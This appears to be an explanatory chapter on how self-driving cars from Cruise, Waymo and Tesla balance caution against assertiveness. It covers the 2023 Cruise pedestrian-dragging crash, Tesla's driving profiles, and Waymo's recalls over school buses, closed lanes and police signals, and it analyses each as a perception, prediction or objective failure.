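On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi with nobody inside was waiting at a red light beside a human-driven Nissan. After the light turned green, a woman started across the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane but stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the robotaxi's path, and the Nissan's driver fled.

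Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent examined the crash. According to Exponent, the woman landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The software sent its first braking command a quarter of a second before impact, and the car hit her at 18.6 mph.

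The robotaxi ran over her and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. A twentieth of a second later it started moving again to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Her body resisted the car's movement, so one rear wheel turned differently from the others. The software treated this as a malfunction and stopped the car, which might otherwise have gone on for up to 100 feet. The woman survived with severe injuries.

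Cruise's software chose how to respond to a collision partly by which part of the car had been hit, which it inferred from where it had been tracking objects just before the impact. The woman was so low and so close to the car that the lidar sensors could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the software concluded that the car had been hit on its side. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact led to the milder response of stopping in the outermost lane.

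The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, so it should not have needed to move. But Cruise's map mislabelled the edge of that lane, and the software did not classify the location as a valid stopping place.

### Why a car would pull over after a crash

After most collisions, a car should leave the traffic lane, because stopping there may cause another crash or hold up an ambulance. Cruise had particular reason to care, because San Francisco officials had complained that its cars blocked traffic and got in the way of emergency crews. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the aim of the manoeuvre as minimising safety risks and other disruption after a collision.

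Engineers call the state the car is meant to reach a "minimal risk condition". The safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the name is misleading, because the industry definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not one that minimizes it.

Being out of traffic is a good proxy for being safe after a scraped bumper. It fails when somebody may be under the car, because moving is then the main danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staying in the lane until someone has checked the car carries an expected harm of 1, and that dragging a person carries a harm of 1,000. Pulling over is then better only if the chance that someone is trapped is below one in a thousand. That chance is almost certainly below the threshold after a bump with another car, but it is much higher after the car has hit something the size of a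 person and lost track of it.

Exponent found that the software's failure to keep classifying the woman as a pedestrian did not affect the car's decision to pull over. After a collision, Cruise's software treated everything except motor vehicles and similarly large objects as a possible person, so its response already covered the case in which the car had hit someone. The car pulled over because the software had the location of the impact wrong. Exponent added that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

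Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed their approval before moving, and *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) also concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging. Cars that waited would block some lanes after minor bumps. It is less certain how quickly the staff would have understood the situation. According to interview notes, one of them saw the woman thrown onto the car's hood, but Fortune (2024) reports that the investigation could not establish exactly what the team saw that evening.

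### The software change

In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 copies of its driving software. The defect could make a car pull over when it should stay still, for instance after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in front of it. Cruise updated the part of the software that detects collisions and selects the response. According to Cruise, a car with the update would have remained stationary in the October crash.

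It isn't clear from the filing what the update changed. It may have made the software better at locating an impact, which would be a perception fix. Or it may have expanded the kinds of collision after which the car stays stopped, which would change the rule. The second change would protect people even when the sensors misjudged where those people were.

Cruise estimated that the defect could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven a little over 5 million miles by then, which implies a chance of about 5% to 40% that at least one such collision would already have happened. At the estimated rate, a fleet that drove 100 million miles a year would average one to ten such collisions annually. The day after the 2023 crash, Cruise's chief executive reportedly called it an "edge case", and the company kept its cars on the road.

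### What better sensors would not have changed

With perfect perception, the software would have registered a frontal impact and kept the car still. The dragging was therefore mainly a perception failure, made worse by the error in the map. But the rule also let the car start a movement that could cause terrible injuries on the basis of a single uncertain reading. As in Tempe, the specification test leaves out this part of the problem, because it assumes perfect readings and so doesn't account for the value of waiting to check them.

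The first impact involved a failure of prediction. Before the Nissan hit the woman, the robotaxi's software had predicted paths for both that were consistent with a collision. But it checked those paths only for conflicts with its own route, not with each other. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman objects that the robotaxi could have stopped in time if it had reacted as soon as she entered its lane. That would have left the software no time to recognise her, since Exponent put the last moment for braking at 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed. His argument is stronger if the reaction is timed from when the Nissan hit her, which happened 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did and in full view of its cameras.

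Koopman also points out that the robotaxi had earlier accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was walking through its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. This looks more like a problem with the objective, since the prediction was correct and better forecasting would not have made the car slow down. A slower car would have been further back when she landed in its lane and would have needed less room to stop.

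California law requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to take due care and to slow down or take other action as necessary. Koopman considers the acceleration inconsistent with this rule, though the car had a green light and the woman was crossing against the signal. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into whether Cruise cars used "appropriate caution around pedestrians" after reports of two crashes involving pedestrians and two other cases in which the cars encroached on people in crosswalks.

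Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude for Cruise's failure to tell regulators clearly about the dragging, but the firm was not asked to assess the safety of the cars. Its clients were Cruise and General Motors, and Smith (2024) notes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the firm's report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. Exponent relied on data from Cruise and did not review the company's safety culture.

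The public version of Exponent's report also redacts the tables on collision severity and response, so outsiders can't check what the car would have done if it really had hit a pedestrian with its side. If it would still have pulled over, with an injured person lying beside its wheels, that would be a specification failure. Exponent reviewed Cruise's reasons for its choice of pull-over areas, but that passage is redacted, so it is unclear how much the city's complaints about blocked streets influenced the rule.

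## Too timid or too bold: how Waymo and Tesla set driving style

Cruise's car moved after a crash when it should have stayed where it was. In November 2025, a Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona, stayed still when it should have moved. A teenager had opened the door and got out while the car was going 35 mph. The car braked hard but ran over his foot at 4 mph, then stood on it for more than eight minutes until emergency workers lifted the car off. His foot wasn't broken. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a review of the company's crash reports, suggests that Waymo may have made its cars more reluctant to move after a crash because of the Cruise incident. This is a guess, since nobody outside Waymo has seen the software. The two cases show that a rule to stay still after a crash protects a person under the car's body but harms one whose foot is under a wheel.

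### What a stop costs other people

Waymo told CNN (2026) that its cars pick the safest option when a situation is uncertain, which can mean stopping. Stopping is a reasonable proxy for safety because a stopped car can't drive into anyone, but everyone else still has to get around it.

In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo onto US 101 near San Francisco, although the car wasn't approved for freeways. It stopped in the right lane about 30 metres past an on-ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles joined the freeway and got past. Then an SUV swung around the Waymo and hit a pickup truck in the next lane. The pickup broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below, and two people in it complained of back pain. Nothing hit the Waymo, so a reward that penalised only the car's own collisions would not have penalised this stop.

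Most stalls cause only delays. *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* (Wilson, 2026) describes a driver who sat behind two motionless Waymos through ten green lights before she called 911.

Hesitation does more harm when many cars hesitate at once. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to a third of San Francisco. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm before they go. So many cars asked at once that the requests piled up and cars stalled in the street. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that one of the city's 911 dispatchers spent 53 minutes on hold with the company's hotline for first responders. Asking for help is a sensible precaution for one car, but testing it one car at a time would not have revealed the backlog.

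### Who runs into whom

A common complaint about cautious robotaxis is that they stop unexpectedly and get hit from behind. Understanding AI examined 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 in which a driverless Waymo was involved and somebody was hurt or an airbag went off. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind:

| What the Waymo was doing | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Standing at a stop sign or traffic light | 24 |
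| Moving | 13 |
| Yielding to a pedestrian or another vehicle | 6 |
| Stopped to pick up or drop off a passenger | 4 |
| Standing in a line of cars that a speeding driver hit | 1 |

In 25 of these, the Waymo was stopped where any car would have been. Driving style could have played a part in the other 23, though it is seldom clear from the reports whether it did. In one, the Waymo had stopped because it detected a "potential nearby emergency vehicle" that may not have existed. In another, a Waymo was pulling into a parking lot when a motorcyclist hit it from behind. The rider ended up in front of another car and died in hospital.

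A count like this can't show whether Waymos get hit more often than other cars. That takes a rate per mile for Waymos and one for human drivers. The best source for both is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, its researchers Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports that companies must file after even a slight bump, and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They compared Waymo's rate per mile with the rate of police-reported crashes among human drivers in the same urban areas and years, leaving out freeways. Waymos rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often.

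The two percentages explain why rear impacts dominate Waymo's crash list even though Waymos are hit from behind less often than human drivers. In an ordinary two-car rear-end crash, one driver hits and the other gets hit, so the two rates are about equal across all human drivers. If each of those rates is set to 100, Waymo's are 9 for hitting and 60 for getting hit. That ratio of nearly seven to one comes mostly from how rarely Waymos hit the car in front.

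This is good evidence, with some limits, that Waymo's caution did not make other drivers more likely to hit its cars. The data end in December 2024, before people noticed the cars driving more boldly. The method also excludes light bumps, and the researchers judged only 14% of crashes involving a stationary automated car serious enough that someone might have called the police. If needless stops mostly cause small bumps in slow traffic, the comparison would leave out much of the harm they do.

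### Injuries inside the car

Hard braking can hurt people even when nothing hits the car. In August 2026 the news site TechCrunch published workplace-injury records for test drivers at Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. The records show at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains, according to Richman (2026) in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*. Transdev, the contractor that employs Waymo's test drivers, reported 11 injuries for 2025, according to Mogg (2026) in *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars*.

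One Waymo braked so hard for children in its path that the test driver needed 175 days off work. Most people would accept that injury if braking so hard was the only way to avoid hitting the children. But a driver in Phoenix missed more than 150 days of work after an unexplained braking event, and Zoox drivers described violent stops that protected no one because the cars were braking for road debris that wasn't there.

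Braking for imaginary debris is a perception failure, but deciding how hard to brake for something that is only probably there is a choice about the objective. Uber's one-second delay before braking left the risk with pedestrians, whereas braking immediately moves it to the car's occupants and the people in vehicles behind. Zoox replied that hard braking is sometimes necessary, and both companies pointed to the millions of miles their test fleets cover. Nobody can tell whether 24 injuries is a lot without the mileage over which they occurred or a figure for people who drive ordinary cars all day.

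### "Confidently assertive"

By the autumn of 2025, people in San Francisco had noticed that Waymos were driving less timidly. Bindley (2025) collected their accounts in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*. One driver followed two Waymos that zigzagged between lanes through a tunnel. At a four-way stop, a Waymo set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes seconds later without signalling. Police in San Bruno pulled one over for making a U-turn at a no-U-turn sign.

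Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, confirmed that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. He said Waymo could not have expanded in a city as busy as San Francisco without the change. His example was a driver stuck behind a stopped delivery truck, who shouldn't cross a double yellow line but shouldn't obstruct traffic either. A person will go around the truck, and Waymos now do the same.

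Ludwick's example is harder to write as a numerical penalty than it sounds, because the car needs to recognise whether the vehicles ahead are parked or queuing, and the length of the delay doesn't settle that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the planner treats crossing the line as equal to 60 seconds of delay. The car will go around a truck that will be unloading for ten minutes, but it will also pull out to overtake a row of cars at a red light that will last 90 seconds. Raising the penalty to 120 seconds keeps the car in the queue and still lets it pass the truck. But the car would then wait behind a truck making a 90-second delivery, and it would still overtake a queue held up by a long freight train.

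Waymo has not published what it changed. It may have lowered a general penalty on close gaps, taught the cars particular manoeuvres such as passing a parked truck, or retrained the whole system on bolder driving. The sightings don't settle this either. The U-turn could have been a deliberate trade-off, or a perception failure in which the car missed the sign. Waymo would not discuss individual violations. When a resident passed on a friend's story of a Waymo rolling through a stop, the company answered that its cars are designed to stop fully. A commentator at Pixel Envy's *Waymo Data Indicates Dramatic Safety Improvements Over Human Drivers* found it "baffling" that Waymo seemed to be using its good safety record as a cushion for experiments, though that is also an inference. Ludwick said the reason was that timid cars cause trouble too, and the stalls support his explanation.

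Riders and pedestrians judged the change differently. One passenger, who used to avoid Waymos downtown because they got stuck, now takes them there, though some of the gaps they take make her wince. A man in a crosswalk was startled when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had cleared its front bumper. The car's path was clear and it didn't touch him, so an objective that measured only collision risk would have barely penalized the move.

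### Close calls that no crash statistic counts

CNN's investigation, broadcast in June 2026, drew on about 1,200 incidents from police reports, calls for service, council meetings and other public records. The reporters found Waymos on the wrong side of the road, on light-rail tracks and blocking ambulances. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, cites CNN's written report, in which San Francisco residents described close calls with pedestrians, cyclists, schoolchildren, crossing guards and wheelchair users. One cyclist is suing over brain and spinal injuries that she says she suffered in a collision with Waymos blocking a bike lane.

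The evidence doesn't show that the bolder driving caused these incidents. CNN's summary doesn't separate incidents before the change from those after it, and close calls were happening before it. Of 30 San Francisco crossing guards interviewed in 2024, nearly a quarter had had a close call with a Waymo, according to NBC News' *Crossing guards say driverless cars nearly hit them in crosswalks*. One guard thought the car had failed to recognise her, a problem that putting more weight on politeness in the objective wouldn't fix. Waymo completes more than half a million rides a week, so 1,200 incidents could be a very low rate, but the records include only incidents that someone reported.

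People also disagree about what a close call is. In August 2026, a two-year-old fell in a San Francisco crosswalk and a Waymo stopped within 13 feet of her. Her father called it a near miss, while Waymo maintained that the car would not have hit her (Maxwell, 2026, *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley*). Both could be right, because 13 feet is enough to avoid contact but far too little for a parent whose child is lying in the road.

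Federal and state rules don't require Waymo to fully track near misses, and an Arizona bill that would have made companies report them did not pass. If bolder driving frightened more people without injuring more, the crash comparisons would show no change.

### One dial, or caution that depends on the scene

On the night of 4 July 2026, Waymos in San Francisco were both too timid and too bold. After a fireworks show, they blocked junctions and delayed some people for more than three hours. At least two also drove over exploding fireworks, and one of those caught fire, according to Small (2026) in *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road*. A single setting for boldness could not have prevented both problems, because turning it up might have cleared the junctions but also sent more cars over the fireworks.

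A crash in Santa Monica in January 2026 shows how much can depend on adjusting to a particular street. A Waymo hit a nine-year-old near an elementary school during morning drop-off, causing minor injuries. It had been doing 17 mph in a 25 mph zone and braked to 6 mph before the impact. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) reports that Waymo's computer model put the impact speed for a fully attentive human driver at about 14 mph. Safety experts told Axios that avoiding crashes also takes context and judgement, not only quick reactions. The model compares reactions only after the child has appeared, so it doesn't show whether a careful parent driving past a school at that hour would already have been going slower.

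The car might have stopped in time if it had been driving slightly slower. The distance a car needs to stop grows with the square of its speed, so the braking that took this car from 17 mph to 6 would have brought it to a complete stop from just under 16. Forty feet away, the road was a school zone with a limit of 15. The calculation is rough because it assumes the child would have appeared at the same distance ahead. Driving at 15 mph instead of 17 adds less than two seconds per hundred metres, which is a small delay outside a school at drop-off time. Applied to a whole city, the same reduction would make travel on every street at that speed take 13% longer for little benefit.

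According to SlashGear's *'Horrifying Wake Up Call'*, NHTSA's investigation of the crash goes beyond speed limits to the car's "intended behavior in school zones and neighboring areas". The regulator is in effect asking what the car's objective was. The car was under the limit and reacted fast, so checking only its speed against the limit and its reaction time would not have revealed a problem with its approach.

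### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla lets the driver choose the driving style. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software steers, brakes and changes lanes in privately owned cars, while the person at the wheel has to watch the road and remains responsible. By late 2021, drivers could choose between profiles called Chill, Average and Assertive. In Assertive, the car followed other cars more closely and changed lanes more often, and Tesla warned in the menu that it might "perform rolling stops", meaning that it would pass a stop sign slowly without stopping.

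In January 2022, after meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled 53,822 cars to remove the feature. Its recall filing gives the exact conditions. The car would roll through only if all of these were true:

- the driver had switched the feature on
- the junction was an all-way stop
- the car was travelling below 5.6 mph
- the software detected no relevant moving cars near the junction
- it detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near the junction
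- visibility was sufficient
- every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less

If any condition failed, the car stopped completely. Tesla removed the feature in an over-the-air update the following month. The company reported no crashes or injuries from the feature, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, insisted there had been no safety issue.

These conditions are a careful attempt to vary caution with the scene. They pick out the quiet junctions where a full stop achieves least, and many human drivers do something similar. But the law requires a full stop at a stop sign even when the junction is empty. Stopping also has a safety benefit. The conditions depend on what the software detects, and a full stop gives the sensors another second or two to detect a pedestrian it has missed, which might save that person. Even according to the filing, entering an all-way stop without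 stopping may increase the risk of a collision.

### From Sloth to Mad Max

Tesla kept the profiles after the recall. In October 2025 it released one called Mad Max, which it described in its release notes as faster than the Hurry profile, with more frequent lane changes. The profiles then ranged from Sloth through Chill, Standard and Hurry to Mad Max. NHTSA responded that it was in contact with Tesla about the new profile and that the person behind the wheel is fully responsible for obeying traffic laws.

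A menu like this works well if drivers mainly differ in how much they value their time, but badly if the right amount of caution depends on the street. In the earlier example of the ramp and the school bus, the car stayed on the ramp when the weight on the gap was high and drove past the bus when it was low. If those settings were labelled Chill and Mad Max, the driver would be choosing between the two mistakes. Tesla's real profiles may be subtler, and they may not change some behaviour, such as stopping for a bus. The company describes how they affect speed and lane changes but not how the software implements them.

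NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) opened the main federal investigation of Tesla's traffic violations on 7 October, about a week before the Mad Max profile came out, though the investigation is often linked with that profile. The document covers about 2.9 million cars and lists 58 incidents, with 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In most of the incidents, the car ran a red light or drove into a lane meant for oncoming traffic.

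Some of the cars that ran red lights had first stopped completely. A faulty objective could have made them drive impatiently, or the software could have read the wrong light. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. Repeated failures in one place look more like a misread signal than a bold driving style. Drivers who choose a fast profile haven't agreed to run red lights, and NHTSA is also examining whether the cars warned their drivers and left them time to step in.

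In December 2025, NHTSA sent Tesla a detailed request for data, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). By then the agency had counted at least 80 traffic-law violations, according to 32cars.ru's *NHTSA widens investigation into Tesla’s FSD after 80 traffic-law violations*. The investigation was still open in March 2026, when Electrek listed it as one of three into the same software. It began as a preliminary evaluation, which NHTSA can either close or upgrade to an engineering analysis that may lead to a recall.

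### Whose preference counts

A person who picks Tesla's Mad Max mode saves time, but a cyclist in the next lane shares the risk without having a say in the choice. Waymo sets the driving style for all its cars, which at least allows it to consider everyone on the street, but its passengers are the ones who pay, so it may have an incentive to favor them.

Asking people how a self-driving car should drive doesn't settle the right style, because their answers depend on whether they are riding in the car or driving near it. One San Francisco resident told Bindley that she makes rolling stops herself when it is safe. She doesn't want to be stuck behind a Waymo that stops at an empty junction, but she also doesn't entirely trust a Waymo to judge when the junction is safe. Studies of passengers' preferences would capture only part of her view.

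Until recently, police in California had nobody to ticket when a driverless car broke the law. The officers who stopped the Waymo in San Bruno for an illegal U-turn could only talk to an employee, who apologized over the car's speaker. The state has since adopted rules that let police cite the companies. Strict enforcement of the written law would discourage illegal U-turns, but it might also discourage companies from letting their cars cross a double yellow line to get past a truck, which most drivers behind would want them to do. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith described a similar conflict to Understanding AI after another vehicle hit a Waymo waiting in a no-stopping zone. He said one could ask whether the stop was lawful or "would a taxi stop here?"

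Tesla will find it harder to leave driving style to drivers as it removes them from its cars. In October 2026 NHTSA was reviewing a petition alleging that the company's driverless taxis speed in active school zones. The agency estimates that the fleet has about 1,000 vehicles (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*). These cars have no driver who could choose a slower profile or be blamed for choosing a fast one.

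## School buses, closed lanes and police signals: Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026

A driver can usually go if the light is green, the lane is open and nobody is in the way, but a stopped school bus, a row of cones or a police officer can override all of that. Between December 2025 and November 2026, Waymo filed four recalls because its cars had kept going in situations like these. A recall is a formal notice of a safety defect. For a robotaxi the remedy is usually a software update, so the cars can often stay on the street.

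### Stopping for the bus, then passing it

US drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In the Atlanta case that led to a federal investigation in October 2025, a driverless Waymo stopped at first. According to NHTSA, it then steered around the front of the bus, close to where children were getting off, and drove past the stop arm on the other side.

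School buses in Austin, Texas, carry cameras that film passing cars. The school district told NHTSA that it had recorded 19 Waymos passing its buses illegally since the start of the school year. In one case, according to The Robot Report, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

A cautious driver takes the flashing lights to mean that children may step into the road, including some hidden by the bus. The driver waits even when no child is visible, and checks for stragglers after the stop arm folds in. As in the earlier example with the ramp and the bus, the objective needs an attribute for what the bus is doing as well as one for gaps.

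NHTSA had to define that attribute when it sent Waymo its questions. Its definition covers passing a bus that is preparing to load or unload, is doing so, or is just finishing, as well as any bus with its arm extended. Cameras can detect an extended arm fairly easily, but recognising a bus that is about to load is harder because the car has to predict what the bus driver and the children will do next.

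### A rule against blocking buses

Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its software has features to keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, such as city buses and school buses. While a car was waiting for a school bus, the software could classify the car as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would then start moving again to get out of the way.

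These features had existed for some time without causing the problem. It appeared with a release that Waymo deployed widely in mid-September 2025, which changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions.

A change in prediction can change what the car does even if nobody changes the penalty weights, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the penalty is 100 points for passing a stopped school bus and 1 point per second for waiting. Waiting also adds 2 points per second for blocking a priority vehicle, multiplied by the probability that the car is blocking one. The children need 45 seconds. If the software puts that probability at 10%, the penalty for waiting is 45 + 9 = 54 points, and the car waits. If a new release puts it at 90%, the penalty for waiting is 45 + 81 = 126 points, and the car passes the bus.

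Perfect prediction would have prevented some of these passes, because a bus that is letting children off isn't trying to move, so the waiting car isn't blocking it. But a city bus might really be stuck behind a Waymo that has stopped for a school bus. Even with perfect prediction, the software could then send the car past the children to let the city bus through, which would be a specification failure. Waymo's remedy addressed this with updated software that no longer puts getting out of the way ahead of staying stopped for a school bus.

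Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, and the company updated all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. By then it knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions. Austin's school district had asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children were travelling to and from school. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined.

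### After the update

Five of Austin's 19 cases of Waymo cars passing school buses came after the company had assured the district that software updates would solve the problem, and by late January the count had reached 23, according to Education Week (2026).

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of one of the later cases. On the morning of 12 January, a Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus. It sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop.

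The recall remedy could not have prevented this, because a rule about staying stopped for active signals doesn't apply once the car treats the signals as inactive. The car's question was sensible, but a wrong "no" could kill a child, while a wrong "yes" would delay the car by less than a minute. A careful designer might therefore require a second check before the car moved, at least when its cameras suggested that the lights were flashing.

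On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier remedy was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. The agency will also look for the causes of those later incidents.

NHTSA can open a query without having found that the update failed, and it has kept the total number of incidents confidential. The cars drove for about nine weeks between the September release and the end of the update, and for almost a year between the end of the update and the query. If they had wrongly passed 12 buses in the first period and 20 in the second, most incidents would have come after the update even though the weekly rate had fallen by about 70%. Even after a large fall, the cars would still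 be passing some buses they should have stopped for.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March", according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car is cited only if somebody records the violation and the police act on it.

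### Cones that leave room for a car

In April 2026, Waymos in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into freeway construction zones six times, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. One passenger told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as it approached a merge. Waymo restricted freeway driving, and in June it recalled 3,871 cars.

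A cautious driver won't drive through a line of cones, even if the car would fit between them, because the lane has been closed for a reason. Workers who aren't expecting traffic may be on foot around the next bend.

Many ordinary driving attributes favour entering a closed lane. The earlier cost function added seconds of delay to a penalty for short gaps. An empty closed lane has no delay and no other cars, so its total is zero, and the crowded open lane beside it has a higher total whatever the weights are. An attribute for distance to the nearest cone, like the one in He and Dragan's simulated highway, would help only a little. If the cones stand 20 metres apart, a car can cross the line while staying about 10 metres from the nearest ones. The objective needs an attribute for entering a closed area, and the software has to infer the area's edges from cones, signs and parked work vehicles.

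In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo said the cars may have been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. The update improved recognition of construction zones and gave them more weight relative to other hazards. It also made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June.

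The problem came back in the autumn, with eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three more Waymos drove into freeway lanes closed off with cones.

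California's Department of Motor Vehicles then banned driverless Waymos from the state's freeways, calling their repeated entries into active construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway driving nationwide on 18 November and filed a new recall, 26E086, the next day. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents and was still working on a permanent remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

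The November recall covered 4,488 cars, the figure Rivers gives for the fleet with fifth- and sixth-generation systems. Some press reports give 3,871, but that was the size of the June recall, which covered only the fifth generation.

The freeway pause keeps the cars out of the situations in which they have been failing, without changing the objective. Austin's school district had asked for the same kind of fix when it wanted the cars off the roads at the start and end of the school day. This kind of fix protects people immediately, whatever the cause of the fault, but the freeway pause also stops all the freeway trips the cars would have handled well.

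### A police car that zigzags across the freeway

The day after those three cars entered closed lanes, another Waymo came up behind a California Highway Patrol car running a "traffic break". Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that a patrol car does this by switching on its lights and weaving slowly across every lane, holding back traffic so that crews ahead can clear debris or deal with a crash. The Waymo tried to get past and briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it.

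Hogan had never heard of a traffic break when he moved to California. The first one he met confused him, but even without knowing the rule he slowed down and stayed behind the police car, because an officer swerving in front of him with lights flashing evidently didn't want to be overtaken.

Without the police lights, passing might be reasonable, because a slow vehicle that wanders between lanes could have a drunk driver. The road beyond a traffic break is empty because the police are keeping it clear, and people may be standing in it. It still scores well on delay and gaps, as a closed lane does. The missing attribute is whether someone with authority is holding the traffic back. Distance from the police car can't replace it, since a Waymo on the shoulder may still leave the officer plenty of room.

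Waymo's other November recall concerned officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

A human driver told to wait by a police officer keeps waiting when a passing truck blocks the view of the officer. The instruction applies until the officer changes it or has clearly stopped directing traffic. A reward that scores only what the car can see at each moment can't express this rule. The objective needs an attribute for the last instruction and whether it still applies, so the software has to remember the instruction.

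The car also has to judge who is giving the signal. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer, or if an officer sends it towards a freeway it isn't allowed to use. Ranking an officer's signal above a traffic light would settle the simplest conflicts, but the car would still have to recognise the officer.

Hogan expects Waymo to solve such problems one at a time, "recall by recall". That has worked for other defects in cars, and each fix reaches the whole fleet, whereas human drivers have to learn separately. But it can be slow. Waymo gave NHTSA details of 13 entries into closed lanes before the June recall, and at least 11 more followed in October and November. Nobody has published how many construction zones the cars passed correctly, so the rate of entries may have fallen, but the fix didn't cover every arrangement of cones.

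### Perception, prediction or objective?

The recall filings describe what the cars did and how Waymo changed the software, but they seldom give enough detail to apply the specification test. The standard form has a space for the cause of the defect, but it is blank in both the school-bus filing and the June construction filing. Waymo instead disclosed some information about the causes in the description of the defect.

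NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) refers to Waymos that drove into flooded lanes after detecting the water.

| Recall | What the cars did wrong | Likely source of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | Set off again to avoid blocking a priority vehicle | Prediction and objective |
| Flooded lanes, May 2026 | Slowed but did not stop after detecting possible deep water | Objective, or poor judgement of depth |
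| Construction zones, June 2026 | Gave other hazards priority, or missed the zone | Objective, perception or both |
| Closed lanes, November 2026 | Did not properly recognise and avoid the lanes | Perception, possibly objective |
| Hand signals, November 2026 | Responded wrongly when the view of an officer was blocked | Unclear |

Even the flood recall doesn't prove that the objective was flawed. Slowing down is the right response to a shallow puddle, so a car with a good objective could have slowed instead of stopping because it misjudged the depth. The defect occurred on faster roads, where a car may also have detected the water too late to stop comfortably.

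The traffic break is even harder to classify, because the public evidence is mostly a video. The software may not have recognised a police car. It may have recognised one and predicted that it would move aside. Or it may have perceived and predicted everything correctly, but its objective included nothing that favoured staying behind. The attempt to pass would look the same in all three cases, but each would need a different repair.

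Waymo had also been making its cars more assertive since 2025, which could have made them more likely to go around an obstruction. None of the recall documents makes that connection, and the school-bus filing gives a different explanation.

### A good crash record

Waymo usually answers criticism by citing its crash record. When it announced the school-bus recall, it said its cars had "twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers" (Bloomberg Government, *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents*, 2025).

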